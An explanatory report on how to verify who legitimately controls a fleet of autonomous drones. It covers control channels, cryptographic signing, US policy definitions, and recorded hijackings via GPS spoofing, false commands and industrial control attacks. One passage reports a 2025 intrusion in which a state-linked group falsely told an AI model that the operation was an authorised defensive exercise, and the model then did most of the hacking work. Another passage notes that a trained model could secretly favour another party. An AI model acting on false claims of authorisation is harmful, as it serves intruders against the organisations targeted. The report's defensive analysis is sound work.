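# Verifying who controls a fleet of autonomous machines

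## What does it mean to control a fleet, and whose control is legitimate?

A fleet of autonomous machines is a large group of drones, vehicles or robots that operate under one command and act for long periods without a human at the controls. Verifying control of a fleet means showing with evidence that it is controlled only by the people entitled to command it. The problem belongs partly to computer security, which has dealt with stolen credentials and altered software for decades, and partly to the law of public and military authority, which determines who may give orders.

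Suppose that a country's armed forces keep 1,000 patrol drones, all built by one company, along a coast and a land border. Each drone flies its route for hours without a pilot, navigates by satellite, and takes new orders by radio from a command centre. The company sends software updates every few weeks. An AI model on board picks out what deserves a closer look. One officer commands the fleet, and on a given morning she wants to be able to say that she controls it at that moment.

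A fleet of 1,000 drones is modest by current standards. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of around 400 types, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Pentagon wants an Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Unlike most of today's drones, those in the imagined fleet have no pilots. CSIS counts three to six people behind a single first-person-view drone that hits a target. At that rate, 1,000 drones in the air would occupy 3,000 to 6,000 people, and many of them would quickly notice if a drone stopped responding. Software and a few supervisors can replace most of those people, but then nobody is operating any particular drone,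 and the commander needs another way to find out that she has lost control of one.

An operator can test her control of a fleet by sending an order and watching. If she tells all 1,000 drones to turn north and they do, she has learned that they accept her orders, but not that they would refuse anyone else's. An intruder who wanted to hide the theft would let her orders through and wait, so no number of obeyed orders can prove that she alone controls the fleet. She also can't be sure she controls every drone now, because a drone's last message describes the moment when the drone sent it, and a drone out of radio contact may have changed hands since.

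### Entitlement, acceptance and behaviour

Discussions of "control" often conflate three questions: who is entitled to command the machines, whose orders they accept, and what actually determines their behaviour.

A machine's principal is the person or body on whose behalf it acts, and a legitimate principal is one whom the law entitles to direct it. Who that is depends on appointments, statutes and sometimes court rulings, so nothing aboard the machine can determine it.

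A drone carries out any order whose credentials pass its check. The check examines a number attached to the message, not the person who sent it. If the government dismisses the commander of a 1,000-drone fleet at noon and nobody changes the credentials, the drones will still accept her orders at one o'clock and may reject those of her lawful successor.

A fleet can fail to carry out an order properly even when the right person gives it and the machines accept it. For example, an officer with the proper authority may send drones a valid order to patrol a stretch of coast, and they may accept it and fly there, while an altered program makes their cameras skip certain boats.

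A false claim about who approved a task can be enough to get a machine to carry it out. In November 2025 an AI developer disclosed an intrusion against roughly thirty organisations. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, a state-linked group had told an AI model that the operation was an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work, with humans stepping in at only a few points. The intrusion targeted computer networks and involved no drones, so it is not evidence of how well a military order system would hold up.

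The questions should be kept separate because evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another. Cryptography can establish that an order came from the holder of a certain secret, but not that the holder had any right to give it. A court can rule that an officer is the lawful commander, but the ruling won't affect which orders the drones accept until someone reconfigures them.

### The control channels

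A control channel is any route by which someone can change what a machine does. The patrol drones have five.

| Control channel | Who normally holds it | How control could pass to someone else while the other channels look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | The command centre | Someone with a stolen credential sends orders that the drones accept as genuine. |
| Onboard software | The unit that maintains the drones | An altered program follows the commander's orders except in one situation that the intruder chose. |
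| Navigation and sensor signals | Satellite operators; for cameras and radar, nobody | False position signals draw a drone off its route while it runs approved software and follows a genuine order. |
| The maker's updates | The manufacturer | A properly signed update contains a change that the commander never approved. |
| Trained behaviour | Whoever trained the AI model | The model favours another party in rare situations, although its file is exactly the one the commander approved. |

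An intruder has to act like a commander only when using the order channel. If the intruder uses one of the other channels, the commander can keep giving orders and watching the fleet carry them out, or appear to carry them out.

Navigation signals differ from other channels because the chain of command may not own the channel that carries them. A drone needs outside signals to determine its position. Jamming drowns out the real signals, which tends to be noticeable because the drone loses its position. Spoofing sends false signals that the receiver accepts as real, giving the drone a position that looks fine but is wrong.

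Updates and onboard software overlap, but the difference matters for detection. If someone tampers with a drone's software in a hangar, it no longer matches the approved version, and a comparison can expose the change. A bad update comes with the maker's approval, so it will pass a check that only verifies the maker's signature. Trained behaviour is even harder to check, because an AI model consists largely of numbers set by training, and there may be no readable line of code in which to find a hidden preference.

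The channels also differ in how many drones they can affect. Spoofed signals affect the drones within range of the transmitter, and tampering by hand affects one drone at a time. A stolen order credential, a bad update or a badly trained model can affect all 1,000.

Control of a fleet also depends on the software at the command centre. CSIS argues that the important decisions in drone warfare are moving into this software, which merges sensor feeds, assigns tasks and directs hundreds or thousands of machines at once. It notes that every drone manufacturer in the United States ships its own version. CSIS makes this argument to widen the legal definition of an autonomous weapon, but it also matters for verification. An intruder who altered the command centre's software could control the fleet without touching a single drone. Every drone would still run approved software, calculate its position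 correctly and receive orders with valid credentials. Verifying who controls the fleet therefore requires inspecting the computer that directs the drones as well as the drones themselves.

### What US policy means by control

Official definitions are of limited help here. President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on June 5, 2026 to set policy for AI in the US military and intelligence agencies. It defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through whom authority, direction and control pass "to accomplish a lawful objective". It defines controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed".

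The definition of the chain of command depends on the terms "properly designated" and "lawful", which describe people's legal standing. No sensor or program can measure that, but an engineer can test controllability on a range by checking whether the operator can see what the system is doing and whether the system changes course when told to.

A thief who obtained the command centre's screens and credentials could see where all 1,000 drones are and what they are doing, and could correct any that strayed from the route he had set. He would meet every element of controllability without any lawful authority. Good engineering would even help him, because a fleet that responds promptly to correction is more useful to him than one that doesn't. The definition also doesn't require that only one party have this ability, so the commander and the thief could both fully satisfy it while monitoring and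 correcting the same fleet at the same time.

The memorandum defines "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue "a given set of objectives", but it too does not specify who gives them.

The White House also requires that AI systems operate in accordance with the law, asks for systems that "respect the chain of command", and wants guarantees that no supplier or adversary can disable or alter them without the government's knowledge. Together, these provisions are plainly meant to ensure lawful control. But they only state that aim. Controllability is the part that a test can measure, and a stolen fleet could still get a perfect score on that test.

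### A human in the decision to fire

Much of the public argument over autonomous weapons is about how much a human takes part in each decision to use force, rather than who controls the weapons. With a human "in the loop", an operator selects or approves each target. With a human "on the loop", the machine can proceed by itself while an operator watches and can step in. US policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment". *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, explains that this phrase has no formal or agreed definition.

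None of these terms specifies which human must be in control. A hijacker who personally approves every shot has kept a human in the loop. A lawful commander who sends out machines that choose their own targets may have excellent evidence that the fleet is hers, whatever one thinks of her decision. Whether a human approves each shot is therefore a separate question from who controls the fleet, and the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) accordingly lists interference by "unauthorized parties" as a separate danger from force used against targets that nobody intended.

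Who controls a fleet affects how much human judgment goes into its actions, more than the reverse. Just Security describes two drones made by the US company Anduril, the Altius 600 and 700, that could reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but wait for an operator's final decision because of how the company designed them and how their users run them. Where such a limit depends on settings and procedures, anyone who takes over the fleet may be able to remove it. Rules about human judgment rely on the people who control the machines to follow them, so they don't work if the wrong people are in control.

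In the Modern War Institute article, the researcher Burak Oktenli proposes putting a separate mechanism between an AI system and its actions to decide whether each action is authorised. Misleading inputs to the AI could not influence this mechanism. Before a high-stakes action the system would have to pause, and it would abort if authorisation did not arrive in time. This would help with the intrusion of 2025, where a false story overcame the model's own restraint. It doesn't settle whose control is legitimate, though, because somebody still has to specify whose authorisation the mechanism accepts, in practice by giving it keys.

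### Hashes, keys, signatures, certificates and roots of trust

Nearly every published method for verifying control rests on a few ideas from cryptography.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. A hash function takes an input of any length, such as a one-line order or all of a drone's software, and produces a fixed-length output called the digest. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The Secure Hash Standard, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls such functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a message that produces a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest. Any change to the message will almost certainly change the digest, so the commander can compare 64 characters instead of many millions of lines of code. She can't learn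 from a digest who produced the data, because anyone can compute one.

For that she needs a pair of keys, which in public-key cryptography are two mathematically related numbers. Each participant has their own pair, and keeps the private key secret but can give the public key to anyone. To sign a message, the holder of the private key uses it to compute another number, the digital signature, from the message's digest. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) approves three signature methods, including RSA, a toy version of which fits in a paragraph.

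Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7, and the digest of an order is 4. To sign the order, the command centre raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. A drone that receives the order computes the digest itself and gets 4. It then raises the signature to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the digest, so the drone accepts the signature. If someone had altered the order in transit so that its digest became 5, the numbers would not match and the drone would reject it. The drone never needs the private key, so the key can be kept off drones that an enemy might capture.

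A forger can work out the 7 from the public numbers by noticing that 33 is 3 times 11. In real keys the number to be split has more than 600 digits, and the scheme relies on that being too hard, which it might not always be. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, but the two companies support the US government's call to move to those standards faster. Drones in service for many years may therefore have to change their whole method of checking signatures, and the channel that delivers the change will itself need protecting.

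Even when the mathematics is sound, a valid signature proves only that the message is unaltered and that somebody with the private key signed it. The security of the system depends, as NIST puts it, on "maintaining the secrecy" of private keys. A private key that marks orders or updates as genuine is called a signing key. Anyone who has the commander's signing key, including a thief, can send the fleet orders with signatures as valid as her own.

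The drones also need a way to check whose public key is whose. If 20 officers take turns at the command centre, each drone could store all 20 public keys, but that makes 20,000 entries across the fleet and 1,000 corrections whenever an officer leaves. With certificates, each drone stores only the public key of an authority. A certificate is a statement, signed by that authority, that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder, usually for a limited period and sometimes for a stated role. A new officer sends her certificate with her first order. The drone checks the authority's signature on the certificate, then uses the public key inside it to check her signature on the order. Authorities can certify other authorities, so the certificates may come to look like a chart of the chain of command. They are only a record of it, though, and can be out of date, since the officer dismissed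 at noon still has her certificate.

Each of these checks relies on a key stored on the drone and a program that does the arithmetic. An intruder who could replace either could make the check pass anything. A second program could check the first, but it would need checking too. This chain has to end at a root of trust, a small piece of hardware or code that everyone must trust because nothing beneath it can check it. NIST's *roots of trust* glossary entry includes the definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". In a patrol drone, the root of trust might be a chip that holds the authority's public key and runs the first instructions when the power comes on. A factory made that chip, and someone decided whose key to put in it.

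## How have drones been taken from their operators?

The public record of hijacked drones is short and uneven. It contains one careful experiment, one famous capture that the two governments involved explain in incompatible ways, and reports from a war in which both armies have reasons to exaggerate. Most of the cases involve the order channel or the navigation channel. The outsiders usually gained less than full control. Some could only watch, and others could push a drone off course but not choose where it went.

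### Watching US drones, 2008–2009

In late 2008 US troops in Iraq detained a Shiite militant whose laptop held video from American drones. They found more such files on other laptops in July 2009, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Isegoria's *Insurgents Have Not Hacked U.S. Drones* (2009). The militants had used a $26 program that people in Baghdad bought to download football matches and films. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* pointed out that they did not have to break any protection, because the Predators sent their video to the ground unencrypted.

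Iraqi militants could watch video from the drones' cameras but couldn't steer the drones. IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* reports that officials had no evidence that anyone had compromised control. The link only carries video from the drone, so it can't be used to send commands, although anyone watching may learn that a drone is following them.

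The operators learned of the interception from a captured laptop. They could not have noticed it from their own equipment, since a receiver that only listens leaves no trace on the drone or at the ground station. The US government had known about the unencrypted link since the Bosnian campaign of the 1990s but had assumed that local adversaries would not know how to exploit it. In *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), the security researcher Steven Bellovin suspected a combination of causes: video was hard to encrypt when engineers designed the Predator, encryption costs money, and somebody has to manage the keys. Every terminal that shows the video needs a key, and losing one terminal to the enemy means replacing keys on the others. An unnamed defence official said in December 2009 that the military had dealt with the problem, according to *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents*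 (2009).

A virus discovered in 2011 infected systems used to fly Predator and Reaper drones from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada and recorded the pilots' keystrokes during missions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the virus arrived on removable drives and survived repeated attempts to remove it. Recording keystrokes does not give an intruder control of a drone, but it does mean the intruder is close to the software that issues the orders.

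### Iran and the RQ-170, 2011

In early December 2011 the United States lost an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy, unarmed surveillance drone that the CIA was flying. ISAF (2011), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, announced on December 4 that the operators of a drone over western Afghanistan had "lost control of the aircraft" and had been trying to determine its status. Iran soon showed on television an almost intact RQ-170 that had come down about 140 miles inside the country.

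The most detailed account of a hijacking comes from an unnamed Iranian engineer who said he was working on the captured drone. He told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, that Iranian specialists had cut the drone's communications and fed it false satellite positions, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. By his account, the Iranians diverted the drone through its navigation signals and did not need the credentials for sending it orders.

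US officials blamed a malfunction. In January 2012 the US Air Force said that it knew what had brought the drone down and that Iran had nothing to do with it, but would not give details, according to StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2012). One unnamed official called the Iranian claim "ludicrous", as the law professor Jack Goldsmith noted when he explained his own doubts in Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*

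The best evidence for the engineer's story is that Iran got the aircraft in one piece, which the officials who blamed a malfunction could not at first explain. The engineer said the underside, which Iran had hidden behind banners, was damaged because the landing site and the home base differed in altitude by a few metres. But an aircraft that failed and glided down by itself might well have damaged its underside too, so the damage doesn't support one account over the other.

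The best evidence against Iran's claims is that the drone should have been navigating by encrypted military signals. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), who had just hijacked a drone themselves, wrote in *Drone Hack* that such signals were "incredibly difficult to spoof" and called the claims "highly questionable". They mentioned a conjecture that the drone might have fallen back on civilian signals when it lost the military ones. Whether it could depends on how its makers programmed it. Neither the United States, which wrote the software, nor Iran, which has the aircraft, has published an answer.

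The operators lost control of one drone and Iran ended up with it, but it has not been established that Iran ever controlled it in flight. Later writing often ignores this distinction. Shrestha and colleagues, for example, present the spoofing as fact. The operators may have been unable to tell at the time whether the drone had broken down or been stolen, because it could have stopped responding in either case.

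### The University of Texas tests, 2012

The RQ-170 affair did not settle how hard it would be to spoof a drone that used civilian satellite navigation. On June 19, 2012, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas tried it at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. They targeted their own unmodified Hornet Mini, an $80,000 unmanned helicopter about five feet long, of a type that police forces use.

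The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) describes the capture of a drone helicopter that its operator had told to hover 50 to 60 feet above the desert. From a hilltop 620 metres away, the team transmitted false GPS signals that made the helicopter calculate that it was rising, so it descended. At about 10 feet, a safety pilot took manual control and prevented a crash. The team repeated the capture several times, and across these and other tests it briefly controlled the helicopter in all three dimensions. The university called this the first known unequivocal demonstration that such a takeover was technically feasible.

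The takeover in the experiment was limited. Shepard and colleagues reported that making a drone crash was not difficult but that controlling it precisely was, because whoever sends the false signals must know the drone's true position to within metres and predict how its autopilot will react. The helicopter was hovering within half a mile of the transmitter, which made it a much easier target than a patrol drone moving along a coast.

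The helicopter's receiver had a standard protection, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, which discards satellite signals that disagree with the rest. If a receiver tracks eight satellites and one is faulty, the other seven signals agree on a position and the receiver ignores the eighth. But if someone counterfeits all eight so that they agree with each other, the receiver has nothing to discard. Humphreys told a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2012 that the protection was ineffective against spoofing for this reason. The helicopter also carried an altimeter, a magnetometer and motion sensors, but its navigation software blended their readings with the false satellite data and did not treat the disagreement as a warning.

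The safety pilot noticed the takeover because he was there to watch for it. The patrol drones have nobody in that role.

### Ukrainian drones in NATO airspace, 2026

On May 7, 2026, a drone hit an oil depot in Latvia and exploded. On May 19, a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down another in Estonian airspace. No allied aircraft had previously shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone. The next day, a drone alert sent people in Vilnius, Lithuania, into shelters and closed the airport. According to *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026), most of the drones that had entered Baltic airspace in the preceding months were Ukrainian, and Russia had thrown them off course. Ukraine had sent its strike drones towards refineries and ports inside Russia.

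Lithuania attributes the diversions to false satellite signals from Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave between Lithuania and Poland. Its communications regulator counted 36 spoofing transmitters there in May 2026, up from three at the start of 2025. The regulator's deputy head said in Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) that they could falsify signals up to 450 kilometres away. The Insider reported that this range covers all of Lithuania, the cities of Riga and Warsaw, and southern Estonia. A group of transmitters on this scale could reach every drone in a fleet that patrols one coast.

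Russia denies interfering with European signals and calls the accusation a smear, but few others seem to accept the denial. The assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body, had already condemned Russia for the interference, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications. It was still affecting the flight paths of Ukrainian attack drones in November, according to Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026).

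It is much less clear how much control Russia had over each drone. Livingstone writes that the interference spikes whenever Ukrainian drones fly towards Russian targets. This would fit an effort to protect refineries and ports with little concern for where the drones went instead, but it would also fit a deliberate attempt to send them into NATO countries. The Texas tests are a reason for caution about the second explanation, because directing a moving drone to a chosen oil depot requires far more knowledge of the drone than confusing it does. The published facts support the claim that Russia diverted these drones from their intended routes, but do not show that Russia chose where they came down.

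The Baltic cases became public at the end of the drones' flights, through an explosion, an interception and an air-raid alert. Wreckage may show who built a drone but not who directed it. In August 2026 Lithuania warned that Russia might stage an attack with Ukrainian drones and blame Ukraine, according to Euronews' *Russia plotting 'false flag' using Ukrainian drones, Lithuania warns* (2026).

### False orders in the war in Ukraine

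In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), an officer in Ukraine's 112th Territorial Defence Brigade, call sign "Secret", says that his unit has also taken Russian drones by posing as their operator and sending false commands. For a time, he says, this made drones disconnect from their real operators and fall to the ground. The unit has made other drones circle until they ran out of fuel. Evidently, some drones in service had no reliable way to distinguish genuine commands from false ones.

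The officer did not say how many drones his unit had taken, and his account comes from one side in a war. He showed the reporters maps of Russian flight paths before and after his unit set up its equipment, and the later paths avoided the unit's position. If the maps are right, the Russian operators noticed they were losing drones and changed their routes.

His unit took control away from the Russians, but it is less clear that it gained much itself, because a drone that falls or circles is useless to its owner but isn't flying missions for Ukraine either. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelenskyy, said in the same week that electronic warfare could neither bring down nor redirect the Russian drones then attacking Kyiv. Drones that it knocked off target struck wherever they happened to be, according to *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever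 they happen* (Stanovych, 2026). Beskrestnov's account and the unit's may concern different drones, and a trick that works on one model can stop working after an update. The analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk that any advantage in this contest is temporary.

### Thousands of robot vacuums, 2026

The largest takeover recorded here began when Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to drive his new robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. The vacuum was a Romo, a camera-equipped model made by the Chinese drone company DJI. According to Lichtenberg's *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (2026), he used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. The login for his robot also worked for almost 7,000 others in 24 countries, according to TechCentral.ie (2026), though TechSpot put the number of devices above 10,000.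 The flaw allowed remote control of the robots and live access to their cameras and microphones, according to *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents.

DJI's servers correctly identified Azdoufal as a customer but failed to limit him to the robot he owned, so he reached other robots without stealing or forging a credential. Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who someone is, from authorisation, which determines what he may do, and the servers failed at the second. Vacuum Wars' *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Exposes Data* explained that encrypting the traffic made no difference, because encryption protected messages on their way to the servers and the mistake was in what the servers allowed afterwards. In the imagined fleet, the equivalent would be a technician whose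 valid login for one drone commands all 1,000.

The other owners did not know that a stranger could look through their robots' cameras. DJI says it found the flaw itself in late January, and it issued automatic patches on February 8 and 10. The company told The Verge, a technology news site, that it had fixed the problem. Shortly afterward, Azdoufal showed that thousands of robots, including the journalist's own, were still sending him data. According to DroneXL (2026), the first patch had not reached every server, and at least one other hole was still open in mid-February. A fleet operator whose supplier says a flaw is fixed therefore has reason to ask how many machines have been fixed and who has checked.

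These household robots were not built to withstand an enemy, so the case is poor evidence about how well a military system is defended, but it is good evidence about scale. The Texas team needed a purpose-built transmitter within sight of a single helicopter, while Azdoufal was at home in Spain and each additional robot took him no extra effort.

### Why approved software and valid keys are not enough

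Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patrol drones fly into an area where someone is sending false satellite signals. The signals don't change the drones' software, keys or orders, so if the commander checks those remotely, all 1,000 drones will pass, even though 100 are off course.

The commander's map won't help either if it relies on the positions that the drones report. A spoofed drone calculates its position from the false signals and reports that position, so she would see 1,000 drones on their proper routes. Humphreys illustrated this for the U.S. House of Representatives with an animation in which a "ghost" aircraft, representing the calculated position, lined up with the assigned destination while the real aircraft did not.

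To discover the problem, she needs evidence of the drone's position that does not come through its satellite receiver, such as a radar track or a sighting from a patrol boat. In the cases above, people found out by examining a captured laptop, seeing a helicopter fall, or learning of an explosion in the wrong country. Checks on software and keys cannot show that a drone is going where its principal sent it, but they are still worth having because they address other channels.

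### Defences against spoofing

The most obvious defence is to compare the satellite position with other onboard measurements, such as those from inertial sensors, which measure a vehicle's acceleration and rotation without any outside signal. If the satellite receiver reports a sudden movement that the inertial sensors did not register, the satellite signal may be false. Humphreys estimated that a false acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared might pass unnoticed in a small drone with cheap sensors, but only about 0.1 in a larger aircraft with better ones. Over a minute, those accelerations would produce position errors of 900 and 180 metres. Even the better sensors only limit the deception, and only if the designers have programmed the navigation system to look for suspicious accelerations.

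Cross-checking also has a weakness that better engineering does not entirely remove. Inertial sensors drift, and navigation systems commonly use satellite signals to correct the drift. False signals that change slowly enough can therefore corrupt the inertial readings used to detect them. Humphreys warned that an airliner's autopilot and pilots might both miss an error that built up gradually.

An independent reference avoids this. Airliners can compare their position with signals from older radio beacons on the ground, which are stronger and harder to counterfeit. Humphreys thought Google's self-driving car was a good model for autonomous machines because it constantly compared satellite positions with laser, radar and camera data. He also said that a check against atomic clocks at the New York Stock Exchange would catch false time signals that drifted 2,000 times more slowly than those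 a popular timing device missed in his laboratory.

Russia has fielded a version of this idea. Its Geran attack drones can now navigate using stored images of the terrain, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). A distant radio transmitter can't easily disrupt navigation by camera, but this method would probably work less well over open sea, where half of the patrol fleet works, because waves look alike.

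Ukraine's National Guard has protected the order channel more simply, by running a fibre-optic cable to the drone, which leaves no radio link to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of those the Guard uses, up from about a fifth. That share shows what soldiers trust, but it doesn't measure how often the drones resist spoofing. The cable suits a pilot who steers a drone to a nearby target, but not a drone that patrols a border by itself for hours.

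Cryptography can help with satellite signals too. Military GPS signals are encrypted to prevent counterfeiting, and engineers have proposed adding digital signatures to the civilian ones. These would give less assurance than a signature on an order, because a receiver works out its position from when signals arrive, and a signature on a message's contents doesn't prove that it arrived at the right time. The proposals for GPS in 2012 would have left five minutes between checks of each signal, and Shepard and colleagues complained that nobody had funded them.

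Small drones remain the hardest to protect. Most rely on GPS alone to follow a route or return home, according to Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*. Because of their limited size, weight and power, they can't carry much of the equipment that protects larger aircraft. The survey lists combined satellite and inertial spoofing detection for low-cost autopilots as future research. It also found no standard benchmark for defences against jamming, and studies that assume different attackers and measure different things are hard to compare.

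The Texas team had proposed a common test for spoofing in 2012. A laboratory would expose each navigation system to four standard attacks, and the system would pass if it detected each attack or was unaffected by it. The team wanted regulators to require that nonrecreational civilian drones heavier than 18 pounds use systems that had passed. This requirement would not have covered the Hornet Mini that the team had brought down at White Sands, which weighed about 10 pounds.

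## What have attacks on industrial control systems shown?

An industrial control system is the set of computers that runs a physical plant such as a power grid, a refinery or a waterworks. Small, rugged computers called controllers open valves and switch breakers on site, while a few people supervise them, mostly through a screen, from a control room that may be many kilometres away. The commander of the 1,000 patrol drones similarly uses a map to oversee many distant machines from one command centre. Attacks on plants have also left a better record than attacks on drones, because a sabotaged controller stays with its owner, who can hand it to investigators, while a hijacked drone tends to end up in pieces or with the hijacker.

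### Normal readings from a failing plant

The best-known case of a false display is Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged gas centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Ralph Langner, a German control-system engineer who analysed the code, described in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) how one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it raised the pressure inside the centrifuges. The operators saw normal readings, and alarm software that relied on the same readings was not triggered. Stuxnet had been active for at least a year when a Belarusian antivirus company discovered it in June 2010, through a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting rather than through the plant's displays.

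Someone who has changed the software on a patrol drone can choose the position, fuel level and camera picture it reports. A display is therefore evidence about a machine only if its readings arrive by a route that an intruder in the machine can't alter.

Other intruders have made no attempt to hide. Between November 2023 and January 2024, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over at least 75 industrial controllers in the United States, including at least 34 in water and wastewater systems, according to *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023, updated December 2024), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners. The owners had left the controllers, made by the Israeli company Unitronics, reachable from the internet with the default password or none. The group erased the controllers' programs, so the equipment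 stopped working as intended, and replaced the normal screen with a message that began "You have been hacked". Anyone looking at the screen could tell that the equipment had been taken over, but could no longer read its measurements there.

An intruder's announcement is not good evidence either. The same group had previously claimed attacks on Israeli infrastructure, and CISA and its partners describe several of those claims as false. A commander who reads online that someone has taken over her fleet still needs her own way to check whether it is true.

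### Attacks through the control room

On December 23, 2015, intruders took over operators' workstations at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, locked the operators out and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. A better display would not have prevented this, because the operators could no longer use their controls. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* says that the attacks on the three companies began within 30 minutes of each other and that the companies believed the intruders had used valid credentials. US investigators based this account on interviews and could not review the technical evidence themselves. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia.

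The intruders had apparently been inside the power companies' networks for more than six months, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a study by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. The companies seem to have had no continuous monitoring of their control networks, and the public learned of the attack when the power failed. At least 27 substations went offline, and probably more, since one company alone reported 30. The intruders also disabled the devices that carry commands to substations, so the operators could not have restored power remotely even if they had recovered their workstations. They flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls. Power returned after several hours, once the companies had switched to manual operation.

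The intruders used malware to get in and to slow the repairs, but SANS and E-ISAC stress that the malware did not cause the outage. The intruders caused it by using the grid's control software for its normal purpose, so the breakers opened in response to commands from the proper control room.

The 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat is the closest of these cases to the theft of a fleet. Viasat's KA-SAT network provided internet access through modems in homes across Europe, and a contractor ran the part that was attacked. On February 24, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an intruder got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the segment from which staff managed the modems. The intruder then sent what Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) calls "legitimate, targeted management commands" to a large number of modems at once,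 overwriting data they needed to connect. US officials blamed the Russian military, according to press reports listed in CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in the NATO-affiliated centre's collection of cyber law cases.

Staff quickly noticed a problem, detecting a flood of hostile traffic from modems in Ukraine at 3:02 a.m. UTC. They were still fighting it at about 4:15, when large numbers of modems across much of Europe began leaving the network, which continued for about 45 minutes. Tens of thousands dropped off altogether. If 20,000 of them left in those 45 minutes, the network was losing more than seven a second. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 machines would have lasted a little over two minutes. By the end of March, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

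Viasat found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the modems' software, the usual update process or the supply chain. Inspecting every modem before the destructive commands arrived would have found nothing wrong. A reporter for Aerospace America described the management segment as one of the company's "crown jewels", and access to it was more useful to an intruder than access to any number of individual modems.

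### Shared passwords

An attack on Poland's energy sector on December 29, 2025 showed that intruders don't always need a management system to reach many machines. At least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with grid operators, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. The attacker disabled the communications controllers at the farms' substations, which usually have no staff on site. He worked site by site, at least partly with automated tools, and many of the devices still had their default credentials. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators could no longer control them remotely.

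CERT Polska notes that companies in the industry commonly use the same accounts and passwords at several sites. A password that works on every machine gives an intruder much of the access that the management system would. The Unitronics controllers had unrelated owners and no common control room, but the same weakness exposed all of them. The most valuable target is therefore whatever gives access to many machines at once, which is usually the management system but may be a shared secret.

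Owners can limit how much an intruder controls after a single break-in. After the Ukrainian attack, SANS and E-ISAC recommended confining each workstation to one area, so that an intruder at the workstation for the eastern breakers could not open the western ones. If ten workstations each controlled 100 patrol drones, a thief who took over one workstation would control a tenth of the fleet. This restriction would not help much against a thief who gained access to the account that assigns the areas.

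### Safety systems on the same network

Refineries have separate safety controllers that shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. In 2017 intruders at Petro Rabigh, a Saudi refinery and petrochemical complex, moved from the office network to the plant's control network and from there to the safety controllers. Their malware, Triton, was designed to give them complete remote control of the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

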